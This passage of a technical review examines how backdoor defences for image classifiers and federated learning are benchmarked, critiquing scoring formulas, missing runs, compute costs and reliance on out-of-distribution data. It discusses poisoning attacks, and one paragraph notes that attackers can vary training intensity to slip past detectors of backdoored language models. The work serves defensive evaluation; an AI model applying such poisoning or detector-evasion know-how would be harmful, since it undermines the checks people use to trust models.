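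Meta-Sift also succeeded against fewer attacks than the list of five suggests. Without any defence, AdvDoor and Narcissus had an ASR below 2 percent on ImageNet-1K, and neither exceeded 6 percent on MNIST. Abad and colleagues left such cases out of some of their comparisons. The evidence for Meta-Sift on ImageNet-1K therefore comes from BadNets, Blended and WaNet, which all change the labels of the poisoned images. Narcissus did work on CIFAR-100, with an ASR of 47 to 84 percent, but Meta-Sift lowered that ASR only by ruining the model. TR gave a more useful compromise there, with an ASR of about 22 percent and a clean accuracy of about 53 percent.

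Several defences considerably reduced accuracy even when there was no backdoor to remove. Undefended models trained on clean CIFAR-100 data averaged about 80 percent accuracy across the four architectures. PDB reduced this to 71.6 percent, NAD to 68.3 and I-BAU to 39.6. A defender who only suspects a backdoor would need these figures to decide whether a repair is worth the risk, and a test that uses only backdoored models doesn't measure them.

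### Scores that reward a ruined model

NAD's ASR on ImageNet-1K was 50 percent whether or not Abad and colleagues had poisoned any data, so it can't measure a backdoor. The clean accuracy was 0.1 percent, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. A model that assigns every image to one class has an ASR of 100 percent if that class is the attacker's target and zero if it isn't, so an average of 50 percent would mean that half of the models had collapsed onto the target class. If they had all happened to collapse onto another class, NAD would have appeared to block every attack.

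Benchmarks with thousands of results need some way to combine ASR and clean accuracy, and a careless combination can hide such failures. Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ACC}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ACC}}$ are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy that the defence causes, written as fractions. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5, and one that cuts the ASR from 95 to 2 percent and clean accuracy from 93 to 91 percent scores 0.955.

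Suppose another defence cuts the ASR from 95 percent to zero but also cuts clean accuracy from 93 percent to 40. Its DER is 0.71, almost as good as the 0.74 of a defence that halves the ASR without reducing accuracy. The formula gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of accuracy, although few users would want a model that had lost more than half its accuracy.

DER also penalises a ruined model less on difficult datasets, where there is less accuracy to lose. A defence that reduced a typical victim model to guessing would score about 0.51 on CIFAR-10, hardly more than doing nothing, but about 0.69 on Tiny ImageNet, where Wu and colleagues' clean ResNet reaches only 57.8 percent accuracy. Even so, they found that most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes. They also found that DER was low against Blended, one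 of the oldest attacks, on all four datasets, while most defences easily removed BadNets.

A model with a low ASR can also misclassify triggered images into classes other than the attacker's. BackdoorBench therefore reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the repaired model classifies correctly. The shortfall in robust accuracy was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes, up to the 200 of Tiny ImageNet. Someone who relies on the model to read traffic signs would care more about robust accuracy than about ASR.

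Abad and colleagues propose a score for a different purpose, which is to measure how consistent a defence is from one dataset to another. For a defence $d$ in experiment $e$, let $\text{ASR}^{D_i}_{d,e}$ be its ASR on dataset $D_i$ and $\mu_{d,e}$ the mean of these values over the $|D|$ datasets. The Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) over $E$ experiments is

$$\text{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}^{D_i}_{d,e} - \mu_{d,e}\right|$$

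A defence with an ASR of 2, 10 and 18 percent on three datasets has a mean ASR of 10 percent and absolute deviations of 8, 0 and 8 points, so its MADS is 5.3. A lower MADS means more consistent results across datasets.

But a defence that destroys every model and leaves an ASR of zero on all three datasets has a perfect MADS of zero, and so does one that does nothing and leaves an ASR of 100 percent everywhere. TR, I-BAU and PDB had the lowest scores, although Abad and colleagues point out that the first two ruin ImageNet-1K models and that PDB fails on that dataset altogether. MADS penalises Meta-Sift, the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, because its results there contrast with those on CIFAR-100. MADS is meaningful only alongside the ASR itself, the same calculation for clean accuracy, and a count of failed runs.

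With those additions, the formula could also measure how much a defence depends on its auxiliary data, if each $D_i$ is a different set of OOD images. In Dai and colleagues' test of TrojanDam with shadow images from CIFAR-100, the four flood sets gave ASRs of 22.6, 28.6, 55.7 and 65.0 percent, for a MADS of 17.4.

### Ten repeats of one experiment

Most results in a large benchmark come from a single run. To measure how much results vary by chance, Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent. Clean accuracy hardly changed for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

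The low poisoning rate may have added to the fluctuation, because at 0.5 percent the attacker alters only 250 of the 50,000 training images. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which images to poison and found that the choice clearly affected the attack at a rate of 1 percent but had little effect at 10 percent. Testers can't avoid the problem by leaving out attacks with few poisoned images, because a careful attacker would prefer them. At such rates, a small difference in ASR between two defences, or between two OOD datasets, is weak evidence of a real difference unless the tester has repeated the run.

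Abad and colleagues ran a smaller test of scanners, in which they poisoned ten models and counted how many Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN identified. The scanners tended to detect BadNets and AdvDoor and miss Narcissus, and on average they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on other architectures. With only ten models, a single detection changes the detection rate by ten percentage points. The test also can't measure false alarms because it included only poisoned models, so a scanner that flagged every model would score 100%.

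### Federated defences without clean data on the server

BackdoorIndicator is the only OOD-based defence in a broad independent comparison. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) implemented 14 attacks and 17 defences for federated learning in *BackFed*. They assume that the server has no clean validation data. This rules out defences such as FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed on clean data, but it allows BackdoorIndicator.

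The CIFAR-10 tests used a ResNet-18 and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker controlled ten of the 100, and each of these trained on poisoned data whenever the server selected it. The attack began after 2,000 rounds of normal training, when the model had a clean accuracy of 74.0 percent, and lasted 300 rounds. Before each test, Dao and colleagues ran the defence for a further 300 rounds without an attack so the model could adjust to it.

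The table compares BackdoorIndicator with plain averaging and with Multi-Krum, which keeps only the updates that lie closest to one another. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and recall is the true positive rate. The ASR is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the distributed attack, each malicious client plants only part of the trigger. Edge-case attacks use rare, unusual images instead of an added pattern. A3FL and IBA optimise the trigger during the attack.

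| Attack | Averaging, ASR | BackdoorIndicator, precision | BackdoorIndicator, recall | BackdoorIndicator, ASR | Multi-Krum, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2 | 10.7 | 66.6 | 81.6 | 12.2 |
| Distributed trigger | 37.8 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Edge-case | 46.6 | 13.6 | 99.2 | 24.4 | 35.4 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 12.9 | 93.5 | 17.2 | 60.5 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 13.5 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

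BackdoorIndicator did worse than no defence against the simplest attack, a fixed trigger, but had the lowest ASR of the three against the distributed trigger. The precision figures may explain both results.

Ten of the 100 clients are attackers and ten clients take part in each round, so a round with at least one attacker has about 1.5 on average. Flagging every update would therefore give a precision of about 15 percent, and BackdoorIndicator's precision was never higher. Against the fixed trigger, its precision of 10.7 percent and recall of 66.6 percent imply that the server discarded roughly nine in ten honest updates and let through a third of the malicious ones. This left few honest updates to dilute any malicious update that passed the test.

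Against the distributed trigger, the server flagged every malicious update and nearly every honest one. The shared model must have almost stopped changing, which prevents it from learning the backdoor but also stops the training. In rounds without attackers, BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1 percent of updates, and the model's clean accuracy was 61.3 percent, compared with 70.7 to 74.1 percent for the five other detectors. The ASR of 2.1 percent is therefore poor evidence that the defence can tell honest clients from malicious ones.

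Even a server that rejected nearly every update could not stop IBA. Dao and colleagues noticed that IBA's optimised triggers fooled the model on up to 60 percent of the test images before the attacker had poisoned anything. These triggers exploit weaknesses that a clean model already has, so filtering updates can prevent only part of the damage.

### Why BackdoorIndicator did so much worse than in Coward's tests

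In Li and colleagues' tests of Coward on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator flagged under a third of the honest updates when it used EMNIST images as its OOD data, and more than half when it used random noise. The choice of OOD images could therefore account for some of the difference. Dao and colleagues do not name the images they gave BackdoorIndicator, and their appendix refers readers to the configuration files in the code for each defence's detailed settings. The choice of images may be the most important setting for BackdoorIndicator, though it is one of hundreds in a comparison of many defences.

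The images can't be the whole explanation, because Flame uses none and also did much worse in BackFed. When Li and colleagues gave the clients very uneven CIFAR-10 data, Flame still caught most of the malicious updates. In BackFed the data was less uneven ($\alpha = 0.5$), but Flame caught only 11.5 percent of the malicious updates from the fixed-trigger attack. BackFed had ten attackers, who took part at random and held different data, while Li and colleagues had one. BackFed's shared model was also far less accurate when the attack began. A programming error could also explain the gap. Dao and colleagues list mistakes they found in other researchers' code, including one in A3FL that let the attacker use impossible pixel values and made the attack look much stronger. They acknowledge that their own code may contain errors.

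Multi-Krum got its good results using information that no real server could have. Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, and it discarded that many. Its precision and recall are therefore always equal, and its false alarm rate in rounds without attackers is zero by construction. BackdoorIndicator was not given this number. Dao and colleagues also slightly overstate Multi-Krum's performance in their summary. They write that it pushed the ASR of edge-case attacks below 20 percent, but their table gives 35.4 percent, and BackdoorIndicator did better with 24.4 percent. They also conclude that A3FL defeats every detector, although BackdoorIndicator held its ASR to 17.2 percent, which is not a defeat by the measure they chose. That result may not be worth much, given how many honest updates BackdoorIndicator discarded.

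The ranking changed again on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each client holds one writer's characters. Against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 83.0 percent of the malicious updates and DeepSight caught 10.4 percent. On FEMNIST, DeepSight caught 93.7 percent and Multi-Krum caught 26.3 percent, even though Multi-Krum was still given the number of malicious updates. BackdoorIndicator caught 42.7 percent.

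The attacker's timing can also reverse a ranking. Krum, the original version of Multi-Krum, accepts only the update closest to the others. The trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each weight before averaging. When malicious clients took part at random over 300 rounds with a fixed trigger, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 5.1 percent with Krum and 82.6 percent with the trimmed mean. When they all attacked in a single round with greatly enlarged updates, it was 75.8 percent with Krum and 0.8 percent with the trimmed mean. The enlarged updates resembled one another, so Krum picked one of them, while the trimmed mean discarded their values as extreme.

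### Shared sets of models for scanners

A good test of a scanner needs many models, both clean and backdoored. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, has released sets of such models in numbered rounds, along with a few clean example images for each model. Researchers who use the same round test their scanners on identical models and don't have to train their own. Because a third party makes the models, the designers of a scanner can't adapt the attacks to suit it.

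Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on their own ResNet-18 models, where it classified 90.7 percent correctly. On TrojAI, it classified 86.2 percent correctly in round 0 but only 61.3 percent in round 11, not far above the 50 percent that guessing would give on an evenly divided set. The later rounds differ from the first in several ways, including the architectures and the triggers, so the drop does not show which change hurt TRODO or whether other OOD images would have helped. It suggests that the results on Mirzaei and colleagues' own models overstate how accurate TRODO would be on models from elsewhere.

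Even a shared set of models reflects choices about how to plant the backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (EMNLP 2025), Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensely they trained language models on the poisoned data and tested existing detectors on them. The detectors worked well on backdoors planted with the usual training settings, but significantly worse when the training was gentler or more aggressive. An attacker can choose the intensity, so a detector's score on a benchmark with only the usual settings may overstate how well it works.

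## What the tests cost in computing time

Rankings of defences can change with the dataset, the attack, the architecture or the out-of-distribution (OOD) images, so a thorough tester would try several of each. Testing every combination can take months of computing.

### Counting the runs

A run is one test of one defence in one fully specified setting. Suppose a tester uses $n_D$ training datasets, $n_A$ attacks, $n_P$ poisoning rates and $n_M$ network architectures, and repeats everything $n_S$ times with newly trained models. The number of victim models is

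$$V = n_D \, n_A \, n_P \, n_M \, n_S$$

If the tester tries defence $j$ with $o_j$ OOD datasets, the total number of runs is

$$N = V \sum_j o_j$$

where $o_j = 1$ for a defence that needs no OOD data. In BackdoorBench's full grid, for example, 960 victim models and 16 defences make 15,360 runs. Adding Pang and colleagues' distillation with their three OOD datasets would take another 2,880 runs, as many as three ordinary defences.

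Some attacks can't be tested at every poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues used five rates, including zero, for four of their attacks but only three for Narcissus. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so it can alter only images of the target class, and each class makes up just 1 percent of CIFAR-100. With three datasets and four architectures, the grid has $3 \times 4 \times (4 \times 5 + 3) = 276$ settings for each defence.

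### When new OOD images require new training

The cost of an extra OOD dataset depends on when the defence acts. A defence that acts after training starts from a finished victim model, so the tester can train each model once and reuse it. If $t_{\text{train}}$ is the time to train a victim model and $t_j$ the time that defence $j$ takes, the total is

$$C_{\text{after}} = V\,t_{\text{train}} + V\sum_j o_j\,t_j$$

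A defence that acts during training affects the model from the start, so every combination needs its own training. With $T_j$ as the time for a complete training process under defence $j$, the total is

$$C_{\text{during}} = V\sum_j o_j\,T_j$$

Each additional OOD dataset therefore adds $V t_j$ of computing time in the first case and $V T_j$ in the second. With 240 victim models, this would be 20 hours for a repair that takes five minutes and ten days for a defence that needs an hour of training.

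TRODO, distillation and fine-tuning belong to the first group. The tester can reuse TRODO's clean surrogate model with every OOD dataset but must repeat the calibration for each one. BackdoorIndicator, Coward and TrojanDam belong to the second group, because the server uses OOD images in every round and each round's result affects all later rounds.

Federated tests can still share some of the training. Dao and colleagues started all their CIFAR-10 tests of defences from the same model, which had already had its 2,000 rounds of normal training. After the 300 rounds of warm-up and 300 of attack, they continued training for another 300 rounds to see how long a backdoor lasted. The warm-up involves no attack, so one warm-up can serve every attack on the same defence. For $a$ attacks, the number of rounds is then

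$$R = 2000 + \sum_j o_j\,(300 + 600a)$$

Testing BackdoorIndicator against five attacks would take 5,300 rounds with one OOD dataset and 15,200 with four. Each additional dataset adds 3,300 rounds, more than the shared training takes. Since ten clients train in every round, each additional dataset requires simulating 33,000 more rounds of client training.

The server's own calculations take little time by comparison. Dao and colleagues timed eight ways of combining the clients' updates, and the slowest took 0.58 seconds. But none of the eight uses images, and a server that runs BackdoorIndicator must also train on its OOD set in every round.

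### Training clients in parallel

Training clients takes up most of the time in a federated test. Older software trains them one at a time, while BackFed trains several at once. Dao and colleagues report that, with 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10 and four A5000 GPUs, BackFed ran more than seven times as fast as FLPoison, another benchmark for attacks on federated learning.

The advantage of parallel training grows with the number of clients per round. The paper's own CIFAR-10 tests used only ten, so the saving there was probably smaller. Parallel training also needs more memory, and although it finishes sooner, it still has to train the same number of clients. If FLPoison kept only one of the four GPUs busy, a sevenfold speedup from using all four would cut total GPU time by less than half.

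### 2,798 runs in 170 days

Abad and colleagues published one of the few cost totals for a large comparison. Their 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, or on average

$$\frac{170 \times 24 \times 60}{2798} \approx 87.5 \text{ minutes per run}$$

On ten machines working in parallel, the same runs would have finished in 17 days.

The total leaves out every run that hit a time limit and all runs of two detectors, Unicorn and Neural Cleanse. Several ImageNet-1K runs stopped after 10 or 24 hours, and others failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. A run that reaches the ten-hour limit takes as long as seven average runs and produces no result. The full grid for the 14 defences besides the two detectors would have 3,864 runs, and more than a quarter of these are missing from the total.

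The whole study used up the annual computing credits of two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. The reported runs used about 78 percent of these credits. Errors, adjustments and preparation used the rest, or about 28 percent on top of what the reported runs used. These figures exclude the experiments on MNIST, which Abad and colleagues ran on another cluster.

The test of random variation covered ten repeats of a single setting. Ten repeats of all 2,798 runs would take about 1,700 days on one machine, or more than four and a half years.

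### What one new defence would cost

The table shows the computing time needed to test one new defence on three datasets, with five attacks, four poisoning rates and four architectures, at 87.5 minutes per run.

| Test | Runs | Days |
|---|---|---|
| One OOD dataset, no repeats | 240 | 15 |
| Four OOD datasets, no repeats | 960 | 58 |
| Four OOD datasets, five repetitions | 4,800 | 292 |
| The same, plus five rival defences that need no OOD data | 10,800 | 656 |

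These figures assume that every run takes the full 87.5 minutes, as it might for a defence that requires new training each time. If the defence acts after training, the same victim models can be reused across OOD datasets. If training the victim model takes 60 of the 87.5 minutes and the defence takes the rest, testing four OOD datasets would take 28 days instead of 58.

The average is only a rough guide. It combines MNIST with the far larger ImageNet-1K, and it is too low for slow defences because it excludes runs that did not finish. Abad and colleagues also give only one total for training victim models and running defences, so the two times can't be separated. For scanners, the average can be far too high or far too low, since some take two minutes per model and others more than nine hours.

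### Scanners need many models

A scanner gives only a verdict on each model, so measuring its accuracy takes many models. Mirzaei and colleagues needed 320 models for each combination of training set and label mapping (all-to-one or all-to-all). They also tested adversarially trained models, which are trained on slightly altered images to make them harder to mislead.

Five training sets, two label mappings and two kinds of training make 20 groups of 320 models, or 6,400 in total. Clean models have no label mapping, so using the same ones for both mappings would reduce the total to 4,800. Half the models are trained adversarially, which takes roughly 11 times as much computing as ordinary training because each image is altered in ten steps before the model learns from it.

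*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a training time of 51 minutes for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with two RTX 2080 Ti cards. At that rate, training the 1,600 ordinarily trained models in TRODO's all-to-one test would take roughly 57 days. Modern hardware and a smaller network would shorten this considerably.

TRODO took an average of 152 seconds to scan a model in the first round of TrojAI. At that speed, scanning the same 1,600 models once would take about three days, and scanning them with all four OOD datasets would take 11. The whole test would therefore grow from about 60 days with one OOD dataset to 68 with four, or to 238 if every OOD dataset required new victim models.

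### Why some scanners take hours

Mirzaei and colleagues timed TRODO and competing methods on TrojAI, using one RTX 3090 GPU. The table gives the average seconds per model for some of these methods. K-Arm reconstructs possible triggers but concentrates its search on the classes that look most suspicious.

| Scanner | Round 0 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO | 152 | 107 | 118 | 984 |
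| MM-BD | 226 | 174 | 178 | 1,214 |
| K-Arm | 262 | 1,743 | 1,581 | no result |
| Neural Cleanse | 574 | over 23,000 | over 20,000 | no result |
| UMD | over 34,000 | over 18,000 | over 90,000 | no result |

TRODO was the fastest in every round, but K-Arm classified more models correctly in three of the five rounds where both have results, including round 0 (91.3 percent, against 86.2 percent for TRODO). A tester who has the extra time might reasonably choose K-Arm for models like those in these three rounds.

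Sharing victim models would save little time when testing UMD. At 34,000 seconds per model, scanning 320 models once would take 126 days, compared with 11 days to train them at the rate above. Trying several auxiliary datasets with a scanner this slow would also take very long.

Much of the difference in computing time between scanners comes from how they handle classes. UMD reconstructs a trigger for each pair of source and target classes, so it runs 90 searches for ten classes and 9,900 for 100. TRODO raises the model's confidence without targeting a particular class, so it needs only one search per image. With 1,000 images and ten steps per image, it computes 10,000 image gradients, regardless of the number of classes.

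The defence in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* has the same difficulty as UMD. The number of backward passes through the network grows as

$$K^2 N_b N_i$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $N_b$ the number of images in a batch and $N_i$ the number of search steps. On CIFAR-10, the search took 2,775 seconds on average over 18 attacks, almost as long as training the model. If nothing else changed, going from ten classes to 100 would raise this to more than three days. The search time also leaves out the first training on the poisoned data and the retraining after the defence has cleaned the dataset. With both included, the process takes about two and a half hours on CIFAR-10.

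*DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a scanner that searches for a trigger one class at a time, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes. On one V100 GPU, the search for a small patch trigger took 66 seconds per class on a CIFAR-10 model and 60 seconds on a GTSRB model, or 11 minutes for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 43 minutes for GTSRB's 43. The time also depends on the attack. For LIRA, which learns an almost invisible trigger, the search on CIFAR-10 took only 9 seconds per class, partly because it needed only a tenth as many steps. An estimate based on one attack could therefore be wrong by a factor of seven for another.

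### Few papers report running times

Abad and colleagues found that only about 5 percent of the 183 papers in their survey report execution time. They recommend timing every defence and comparing the result with the time taken without a defence on the same hardware. The timings quoted here come from several generations of GPU, so differences between papers may reflect the hardware as much as the methods.

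Some defences ran faster on clean models than on backdoored ones and others ran slower, probably because of when their searches converge or because they make extra checks when they find nothing. A cost estimate based only on backdoored models could therefore be wrong for a scanner test in which half the models are clean.

Even on identical hardware, a comparison of running times can be misleading if the defences use different amounts of auxiliary data. *GARD* (2026) presents a defence for models that learn to match images with captions. On one RTX 4090 GPU, GARD took 42.5 minutes, compared with 93 for InverTune, 148 for PAR and 215 for CleanCLIP. But GARD used 20,000 images and InverTune used 50,000, while PAR and CleanCLIP used 500,000 image-caption pairs.

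GARD, PAR and CleanCLIP all went through their data ten times, so GARD took about five times as long per example as CleanCLIP and seven times as long as PAR. If its running time grows in proportion to the data, GARD would need almost 18 hours for 500,000 examples. Its speed advantage comes from using less data, which is useful if a small set is enough, but the advantage would disappear if every method used the same amount.

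A total also doesn't show which steps the tester has to repeat. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which describes a defence for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error), splits its 35 minutes into 18.8 for calibration beforehand and 16.2 for detecting and correcting suspicious behaviour while the agent was running. Three rival methods took hours, mostly because they reconstruct triggers, retrain the agent or process every observation heavily. With a similar breakdown for TRODO, a tester could estimate how long another OOD dataset would take, since they would have to repeat the calibration and the scans but not the surrogate's training.

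## Which defences and datasets get tested

Abad and colleagues had two accounts' annual credits on a national supercomputer and tested 16 of the 183 defences in their survey. They admit that readers could call the choice "cherry-picked". Any tester has to leave out most defences and most datasets. Testers favour small image datasets over large ones, and benchmarks rarely include a defence that needs out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

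### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues collected defence papers from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security, and added two older defences that many papers use for comparison. The number of papers rose from one in 2018 to 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2023. Most papers test their defence on three datasets, and few use more than six. They typically test it on one to three kinds of network and against one to five attacks, and compare it with five or six other defences.

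CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that over 73 percent of defences "are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10", but in their conclusion they write that 73 percent use only those two. These claims differ, because a paper that tests on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet-1K would count towards the first figure but not the second.

The 73 percent figure means that most papers include an easy dataset, though they may well include harder ones too. It can't be the share of papers that used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, because those papers would have at most two datasets each, and then three could not be the usual number. The share that includes ImageNet-1K, about 20 percent, is better evidence of narrow testing. Some of the 183 papers deal with text or graphs, so both shares would probably be higher among defences for images.

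The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, as do the five defences that papers most often use for comparison.

Many papers also leave out clean accuracy. At AI conferences, about 65 percent of papers report the attack success rate (ASR), but only 48 percent report clean accuracy. At security conferences, about 80 percent report the ASR and only 39 percent report clean accuracy. This omission matters for auxiliary data because some of Wei and colleagues' repairs lost more than ten points of clean accuracy with external images while the ASR stayed low, so the ASR alone would not have shown the loss.

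The survey by Abad and colleagues doesn't show how many OOD datasets a typical paper tries. It records whether each defence needs data beyond the training set, but not whether that data comes from another distribution. They recommend that future defences rely less on clean training data and suggest using new samples from the same distribution instead, but they don't mention OOD data.

### How benchmarks choose defences

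A benchmark's selection rules determine which defences later researchers can easily compare with their own. A fourth benchmark, *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), covers images, text and sound. The table gives the number of defences in each benchmark and how many need OOD data by design.

| Benchmark | Defences | Need OOD data | Main conditions for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues | 16 | 0 | Runnable code, simple integration, a spread of categories, preferably recent |
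| Wu and colleagues | 32 | 0 | Classic or recent, easy to implement and reproduce |
| Dao and colleagues | 17 | 1 | Representative of a category, open-source code |
| Yu and colleagues | 7 | 0 | Likely to work on images, text and sound |

BackdoorIndicator is the only OOD-based defence among the 72 entries. Several defences appear in more than one benchmark, so there are fewer than 72 different defences. The count leaves out some benchmarks, such as TrojanZoo and FLPoison.

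Abad and colleagues could have tested a defence that uses out-of-distribution data. Their survey includes BackdoorIndicator, TRODO and Pang and colleagues' distillation, all published at leading conferences in 2023 or 2024, within the period they preferred. BackdoorIndicator works only in federated learning, which they did not test, but the other two work on trained image classifiers. Their rule of including at least one defence from each major category didn't ensure that they tested a defence of this kind, because the categories are based on when a defence acts and what it inspects, not on the kind of data it needs.

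### Why OOD-based defences are awkward to include

Testers who prefer defences that are simple to integrate are less likely to choose one that needs another dataset. They have to obtain the extra images, convert them to the right size and number of colour channels, and check whether their classes overlap with the model's. Even a small mismatch can lead testers to skip a combination of defence and dataset. Abad and colleagues tested a scanner called Unicorn but did not run it on MNIST, because it could not handle greyscale images without changes to its code.

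Wu and colleagues exclude methods with many settings, and methods with several steps that depend on someone else's algorithm or on a rule of thumb. They say such methods are hard to reproduce and can give different results even with the same settings. These criteria might rule out TRODO because of its surrogate model and calibration steps, but Wu and colleagues don't say which methods they rejected, so it is unclear whether they considered it.

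Testing defences with their default settings, as Abad and colleagues did, also causes difficulty because a default auxiliary dataset may not suit a new task. For example, TRODO-Zero uses images from Tiny ImageNet, whose classes a model trained on ImageNet-1K has already been trained on. TRODO's distortions might disguise these classes, but a tester who wanted unfamiliar ones would have to replace the default dataset.

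Dao and colleagues faced a similar choice with BackdoorIndicator. Its designers suggest using EMNIST images for a CIFAR-10 model, but those images would not be out-of-distribution for a FEMNIST model, because FEMNIST is a version of EMNIST. The benchmark also includes sentiment analysis and next-word prediction, for which a server would need out-of-distribution text instead of images.

Rules about data can exclude a defence or remove its main advantage. Dao and colleagues' benchmark bans clean data on the server but still allows BackdoorIndicator. Abad and colleagues give every defender clean images, so a defence gets no credit for working without them, though that may be why a defender would choose it.

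Benchmarks could test the use of out-of-distribution (OOD) data without adding new defences. Of the 32 defences in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, 23 take a set of clean images, which a tester could replace with OOD images. Wei and colleagues did this with seven repair methods, most of which are in the benchmark.

### How missing results distort averages

Some tests start but produce no result, because the defence runs out of time or memory or can't be applied to the model. If the tester then averages only the finished runs, a defence can get a better average by failing on the hardest datasets.

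Suppose two defences are tested on two small datasets and a large one, where the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence is 90 percent. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Small dataset 1 | Small dataset 2 | Large dataset | Average of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A, ASR | 10 | 10 | timed out | 10 |
| Defence B, ASR | 12 | 12 | 30 | 18 |

Defence A appears to be eight points better. On the two datasets where both finished, its lead is only two points, and on the large dataset it gave no protection within the time limit. A tester can include the failures by counting each one as an undefended model:

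$$\bar{A}_{\text{all}} = r\,\bar{A}_{\text{done}} + (1-r)\,A_0$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs that finished, $\bar{A}_{\text{done}}$ is their average ASR, and $A_0$ is the average ASR without a defence in the settings that failed. For defence A this gives $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 90 = 36.7$ percent, about twice defence B's 18 percent. The formula suits repair methods because the defender still has the original model if the repair fails, whereas a defence that acts during training produces no model if it never finishes.

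Yu and colleagues tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 models, each with ordinary data, with noise in some images and with some wrong labels, for 12 settings in total. Neural Cleanse has results for 11 of them, and its attack success rate (ASR) averages 2.4 percent across those 11. Plain fine-tuning has results for all 12 and averages 9.6 percent.

The missing result is for BPP, an attack with an invisible trigger, on ordinary data. Yu and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse failed there because the trigger it reconstructed did not mislead the model. The ASR without a defence was 83.2 percent, and using that value for the missing result raises Neural Cleanse's average ASR to 9.1 percent, which removes almost all of its lead. Neural Cleanse also left the models with an average clean accuracy of only 49 percent, compared with 78 percent after fine-tuning, so it would be a poor choice even with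 the lower ASR.

Missing runs are harder to notice when a chart shows only averages. On ImageNet-1K, Abad and colleagues report an average ASR of 57.1 percent for Reback, a defence that acts during training, at three of the four poisoning rates above zero. Its clean accuracy was 0.1 percent, so these models had probably collapsed onto a single class, as NAD's had. Each model would then have an ASR of either zero or 100 percent.

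An average of 57.1 percent would then mean four models out of seven or eight out of 14. The tests used four architectures, so the total would be a multiple of four if every attack had a complete set of runs. Neither seven nor 14 is a multiple of four, so some runs must be missing from the average. The chart doesn't show how many runs went into each value.

PDB's good Mean Absolute Difference Score may have the same flaw, because PDB never finished on ImageNet-1K. If the calculation left that dataset out, the score measures only PDB's consistency between MNIST and CIFAR-100.

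Comparisons of OOD datasets can have gaps too. Dai and colleagues tried only photographs as TrojanDam's shadow images, so an average over those datasets would be little help in predicting how well the defence works on a server that has no varied photographs.

### Whether cost explains the narrow testing

Yu and colleagues give the most direct evidence that cost restricts testing. They write that they selected four attacks "due to space limitations and training costs". Their table contains four attacks for each kind of data, or 12 of the 17 that the software supports, and they refer readers to their website for more results. Because they give the two reasons together, it's unclear how much cost alone mattered. They also ran their experiments on only three of the 11 datasets they support, and give no specific reason for that choice.

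Abad and colleagues are more emphatic, and consider a detailed comparison of all published attacks and defences impossible, if only because of the computing it would take. Their own tests support this view. Three of the defences they tested, PDB, AIBD and Compatibility Clustering, did not finish within the ten-hour limit in some settings, so the comparison lacks results that a larger computing budget might have provided.

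The compute required is also a plausible reason for avoiding ImageNet-1K. It has more than 20 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and at the usual size of 224×224 pixels, each image has 49 times as many pixels. One pass through the training set therefore processes about a thousand times as many pixels. A group with ample compute for another small dataset might not have enough for ImageNet-1K.

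Comparability with earlier papers explains researchers' preference for CIFAR-10 over CIFAR-100 better than training time does. Training a given network takes about as long on either dataset, because both have the same number of images of the same size. But researchers who test on CIFAR-10 can compare their results with those of most earlier defences, a benefit that Abad and colleagues acknowledge.

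Choosing datasets for their popularity can reinforce the preference. Yu and colleagues chose theirs partly because other researchers already used them widely. They list 32 earlier studies that used CIFAR-10, 25 that used GTSRB, 17 that used Tiny ImageNet and three that used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The only image dataset in their own experiments was CIFAR-10.

Computing demands also don't easily explain the reliance on old attacks. Replacing an attack from 2017 with one from 2023 doesn't increase the number of runs, although some newer attacks take longer to prepare. The switch takes more of a researcher's time if the newer attack has no reliable code. Wu and colleagues attribute insufficient testing to the rapid appearance of new methods, differences in settings and the difficulty of implementing or reproducing earlier work, and don't mention computing demands.

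Missing code explains only part of the problem. About 80 percent of the papers in Abad and colleagues' survey provide source code, which leaves nearly 150 defences to choose from. Published code may still not run, or may run only on the original datasets. In Yu and colleagues' main table, 40 of the 252 combinations of defence and setting have no result. The explanations they give are incompatibility or a failure of the method, so more computing time would not have filled these gaps. For example, CLP prunes batch normalisation layers, which their text model doesn't have.

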